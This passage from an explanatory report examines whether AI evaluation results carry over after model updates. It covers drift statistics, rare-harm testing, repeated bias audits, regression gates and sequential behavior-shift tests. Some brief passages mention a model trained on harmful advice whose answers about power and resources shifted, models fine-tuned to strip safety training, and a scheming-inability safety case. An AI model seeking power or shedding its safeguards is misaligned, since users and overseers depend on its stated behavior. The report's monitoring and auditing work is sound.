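In the hospital example, the pharmacists rejected 12 of the chatbot's 400 answers in January. That suggests a failure rate of about 3% for questions of that kind under configuration C. In June, patients are getting answers from configuration C′. The hospital can apply the January rate to C′ if it has evidence that the answers have hardly changed, or if it knows that whatever changed does not affect how often they fail. Otherwise it needs to run a new test on C′.

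The January answers alone cannot show whether the chatbot's failure rate will stay the same after an update. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations fit rival predictions. The January answers fit the prediction that the chatbot will go on failing 3% of the time just as well as the prediction that its failure rate will rise from 3% to 10% at the next update.

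### A limit on how much behavior can change

Let P be the distribution of the chatbot's answers in January and Q the distribution in June, for the same questions. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of answers:

d = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here A is any set of possible answers and y is a single answer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chatbot can give only three answers to a question.

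| Answer | January | June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Vague | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| Wrong | 3% | 4% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 8 points, so d is 4 points. Any behavior, such as giving a wrong answer or failing to give a correct one, corresponds to some set of answers. Its rate can therefore change by at most d:

|p − p′| ≤ d

For a set of questions, the limit is the average of d over the set. It applies to every behavior, including untested ones, but only if people keep asking the same kinds of question.

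A large d does not prove that a behavior changed. When GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code in 2023, almost every answer to the programming questions was different. d must therefore have been close to 100%, but the programs were no worse.

A change that is small on average can also be large for a few people. Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard was meant to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it could have added no more than about 0.03 percentage points to d over all requests. For the AI researchers whose requests it affected, d could have been as high as 100%. The average therefore has to be taken over the questions the original result was about.

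In practice, the main problem is that nobody can calculate d for a real chatbot, because it has too many possible answers. Logprob tracking and similar tests can show that P and Q differ, but they put no upper limit on d. Kaplan estimates a limit on the change in one behavior at a time, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for that change. For his reasoning model trained on mostly harmful medical advice, this limit was 3 points on the questions about power and resources, and it held only with reasoning on.

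### Rare harms

Suppose a tester asks a model 3,000 dangerous questions and never gets a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore supports a rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The provider then updates the model. The tester runs a change test that can detect only shifts of 5 percentage points or more, and finds no change. Even if the test never misses a shift of that size, the rate of harmful answers could now be as high as about 5.1%, or 5,100 harmful answers in 100,000 such conversations instead of at most 100. The test result therefore gives almost no support for applying the original claim to the updated model.

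A more sensitive comparison needs a large sample. Kaplan calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each version. If many of the questions are rewordings of one another, it could take up to three times as many. Repeating the original test is simpler. Another 3,000 questions without a harmful answer would support the 0.1% limit for the new version, with no need to compare it with the old one.

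### The chance of a year without a change

If changes happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the share of endpoints still unchanged after T years is e^(−λT). Chauvin and colleagues tracked commercial endpoints hourly and detected 0.86 changes per endpoint-year overall and 2.2 at Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate.

| Time since the test | Unchanged at 0.86 a year | Unchanged at 2.2 a year |
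|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 83% |
| 3 months | 81% | 58% |
| 6 months | 65% | 33% |
| 12 months | 42% | 11% |

Pinned snapshots from OpenAI probably change less often. Even at about 0.4 changes a year, the highest rate consistent with no changes having been observed in them, around two-thirds of endpoints would be unchanged after a year.

The constant rate is a simplification because some endpoints change far more often than others. Suppose half never change and the other half change 1.72 times a year. The average would still be 0.86, but 59% of endpoints would go a year without a change instead of 42%. Changes may also cluster, for example when a host replaces its hardware or repairs faults in a newly released model. The researchers tracked each endpoint for only about 12 weeks on average, so a forecast for a full year is an extrapolation. Their strict threshold also missed small changes.

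The table also counts changes of every kind, including many that don't affect the assessed behavior. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, greatly changed GPT-5 Instant's answers about delusions but hardly affected its answers about extremism. If only one change in five affected answers about medicines, which are what matter to the hospital, an endpoint would average 0.17 such changes a year, and about 84% of endpoints would go a year without one. Nobody has measured the actual share, and it surely differs between behaviors.

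### A bias audit repeated after a year

Repeating a test gives the most direct evidence of how long its result lasts. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a startup and how much, keeping the pitch the same while varying the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 could still be tested under its original name.

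That snapshot still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But none of the nine changes was significant alone after Facchini corrected for multiple comparisons and treated the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 answers, as the independent units. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that at least one of these biases changed, but they aren't enough to tell which.

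The general finding lasted much better than the details. Models from all five providers in the study favored graduates of elite universities in all 16 runs over 13 months, but the form of the bias varied. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often and gave them only about €9,000 more. Checking the successor only for unequal amounts would have missed most of the bias.

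Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias, but that an audit result describes a model only as it was on the date of the test. Someone reading an old study can reasonably expect a new model to favor elite graduates until a test shows otherwise, but can't assume that the advantage is the same size. A finding of bias carries over better than a finding of no bias, which would be weak evidence about a model's successor.

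### Regression tests before adoption

A regression test repeats a fixed set of checks to find out whether something that used to work no longer does. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed a way for customers to run such tests on hosted models. The customer writes a "production contract" of measurable requirements, groups its test prompts by the kind of risk they address, and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" blocks the new version if any group falls below its requirement. In their example, a code-writing assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every piece of structured data correctly, and produce no security violations.

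The researchers tried this by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output. Authentication and database code stayed stable across models, while structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data that other software might not expect. A single score for all 25 prompts could have hidden that the problems were concentrated in one group.

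The trial was small, and the researchers acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition. Requiring no failures is also less strict than it sounds. If a group has eight prompts and each runs five times, 40 perfect answers suggest only that the failure rate is below about 7%. That upper limit is higher if repeated answers to the same prompt tend to fail together.

An unchanged average can be misleading too. Reynolds cites experiments in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the overall score moved by 0.7 percentage points, but the success rate on individual questions moved by an average of 6.8 points. The hospital should therefore keep the result for each question and have its pharmacists review any answer that was acceptable in January and isn't now. They should also review the 12 that failed, since an answer can be dangerous even if it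 hasn't changed.

Regression tests work best when the customer controls the timing. The hospital can run them before it moves to a new snapshot, rewrites its system prompt or adds documents for the chatbot to search. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of important cases automatically after each of these changes, then accepting the new configuration or going back to the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also calls for evidence that the old configuration can be restored. If the provider changes something without changing the model's name, the hospital can test only afterwards, and there may be no old version to return to.

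### Cheap monitoring and fuller tests

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking as an alarm to prompt a more thorough investigation, which could save a lot of time. If the pharmacists need two minutes to judge each answer, a full test takes about 13 hours, and testing every month would take 160 hours a year. If they tested only when the alarm went off, an average of 0.86 times a year, they would spend about 11 or 12 hours a year. The alarm itself would cost 14 cents a year.

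Such an alarm can miss changes to safeguards, routing or the app, as well as faults that affect few requests. Monitoring the assessed behavior directly avoids some of these gaps, but it can also miss changes if its indicators are too narrow. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5.

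Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe a test that is more specific than an alarm and needs less work than a full assessment. An auditor gives each prompt to the original model and the current one. Software scores both answers from 0 to 1 for one behavior, such as toxicity. The auditor then bets an imaginary stake, initially 1, that the scores will differ in a particular way. After each prompt, the new stake is

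W_new = W_old × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b and b′ are the scores of the original and current models, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will accept. The function φ sets the bet, and a small neural network learns φ from earlier answers. If the behavior has not changed by more than ε, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch of answers and stop once the stake reaches 20, without the extra false alarms that repeated testing usually causes. If the bets increase the stake by 3% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 100 prompts.

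The researchers tried the test on small open-weight models after fine-tuning them to remove their safety training. For the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and it needed fewer answers to detect larger changes. But the distance ε measures depends on the neural network, so a value of 0.05 does not mean five percentage points. The auditor also needs the original model's answers, and for a hosted model should save enough of them during the first assessment because the original configuration may not be available later.

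Providers know what they have changed, so they could trigger new tests more reliably. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose three rules. Providers would run a full new evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals, update documentation after a measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts, and disclose within a fixed time any change to a component such as the system prompt, classifiers or routing. The third rule would cover many of the changes that outside monitors miss, but customers would not learn from it which behavior had changed. The thresholds for the other two rules are so far only illustrations.

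### Expiry dates

A simple precaution is to put an expiry date on every result. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring. According to Facchini, an audit counts as evidence for up to a year. At 0.86 changes a year, 58% of endpoints would change at least once within a year of the audit. To keep that share down to 10%, audits would have to expire after about 45 days, or 17 days at 2.2 changes a year.

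AI companies also use time limits for their own safety tests. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, has promised internal reports on the capabilities of its most advanced models at least every six months, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Google DeepMind adds a safety margin by setting an alert threshold for each dangerous capability. It assumes that if a model stays below the threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level.

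This assumption is reasonable if capabilities grow gradually, but less so for behavior, which one edit to a system prompt can change completely. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask why a safety argument should remain valid for a given period. It also calls for developers to explain what observed behavior would invalidate the argument sooner.

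An expiry date requires a full test each time, even if nothing has changed, and it doesn't protect against changes made before that date. If a change is equally likely on any day of a one-year period, the outdated result will stand for six months on average. Facchini therefore prefers audits triggered by changes. But these audits depend on someone noticing or announcing the change, so an expiry date is still useful as a backup.

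### Recording the configuration and testing what people use

Recording the configuration takes almost no effort and makes every later comparison easier. Facchini's software did not save the name of the model that answered in September 2025, although this would have required only one more field per answer. A year later, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so the only evidence of which OpenAI model the audit used is the old program code, which leaves some doubt.

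A useful record would include the model name returned by the API, the date, the system prompt, the software versions, settings such as reasoning length, and the individual answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on evaluations, asks authors to state in advance which changes to a model or system should make people reconsider the evaluation.

A customer can record only what the provider reveals. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found none that let an outsider confirm that an API answer came from the system tested in a published safety evaluation. Replicate, which hosts models for other developers, comes closer. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later request the same version. Even then, the test result would apply only to the parts of the system that the hash covers.

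Testing through the interface people use covers routing, safeguards and hidden instructions that an API test may leave out. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole path from input to answer. Checking whether the transmitted data decoded to the intended audio would have immediately exposed one of the failures in that study. The paper also recommends that every compliance claim name the endpoint and the test date.

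This kind of test takes more work. In the delusion audit of October 2025, research assistants pasted 560 messages into ChatGPT by hand. The result may also apply only to one subscription plan, and the tester often cannot tell which model answered. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven providers had both a chatbot and an API, and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. The hospital has an advantage because it runs its own app and can automate the whole test.

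### The cost of retesting

Many organizations could not afford constant full retesting, but few need it. Reynolds argues that after an update, an organization needs new evidence only about the parts of the original argument that the update affects. The hospital can reuse its questions, scoring rules and reference answers. If only the language model has changed, the hospital has no reason to repeat its study of how pharmacists handle cases the chatbot refers to them.

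A smaller test can come first. Suppose the pharmacists judge 100 randomly chosen answers, which is a quarter of the work of the full test, and run the full test only if seven or more fail. If the failure rate is still 3%, seven or more will fail by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 9%, this will happen about 81% of the time. The smaller test would catch a rise to 5% only about 23% of the time, so it suits a chatbot that explains opening hours better than one that gives advice about doses.

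For rare and serious harms, no less expensive method can replace thousands of trials. Providers and public institutes are better placed than individual hospitals to run these trials, and many customers could use the same results. But independent testers may face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either directly or through bans on competing uses that could cover it, and propose legal protection for testing in the public interest.

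An organization that still can't afford adequate tests should use the system for fewer tasks. Reynolds suggests narrowing its approval and recording the untested risks as unresolved. The hospital might let the chatbot answer questions about storing medicines and send questions about doses to a pharmacist. He warns against running a risky system just to find out whether it is safe, because patients would then bear the risk.

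### Safety repairs

Another objection is that requiring models to be stable and tested would delay urgent repairs. A compatibility gate would do more harm than good if it kept a hospital on a version known to give dangerous advice.

Deciding that an old result no longer applies does not require keeping the old model. After an urgent repair, customers can test the repaired behavior first, check related behaviors soon afterwards, and treat their other results as provisional until they have repeated the most important tests. If the fault was serious, the untested repair will often be safer than the old model in the meantime. It still needs testing because repairs can have side effects. For example, Claude Fable 5's score on diagnosing software faults fell after Anthropic gave it a stricter classifier.
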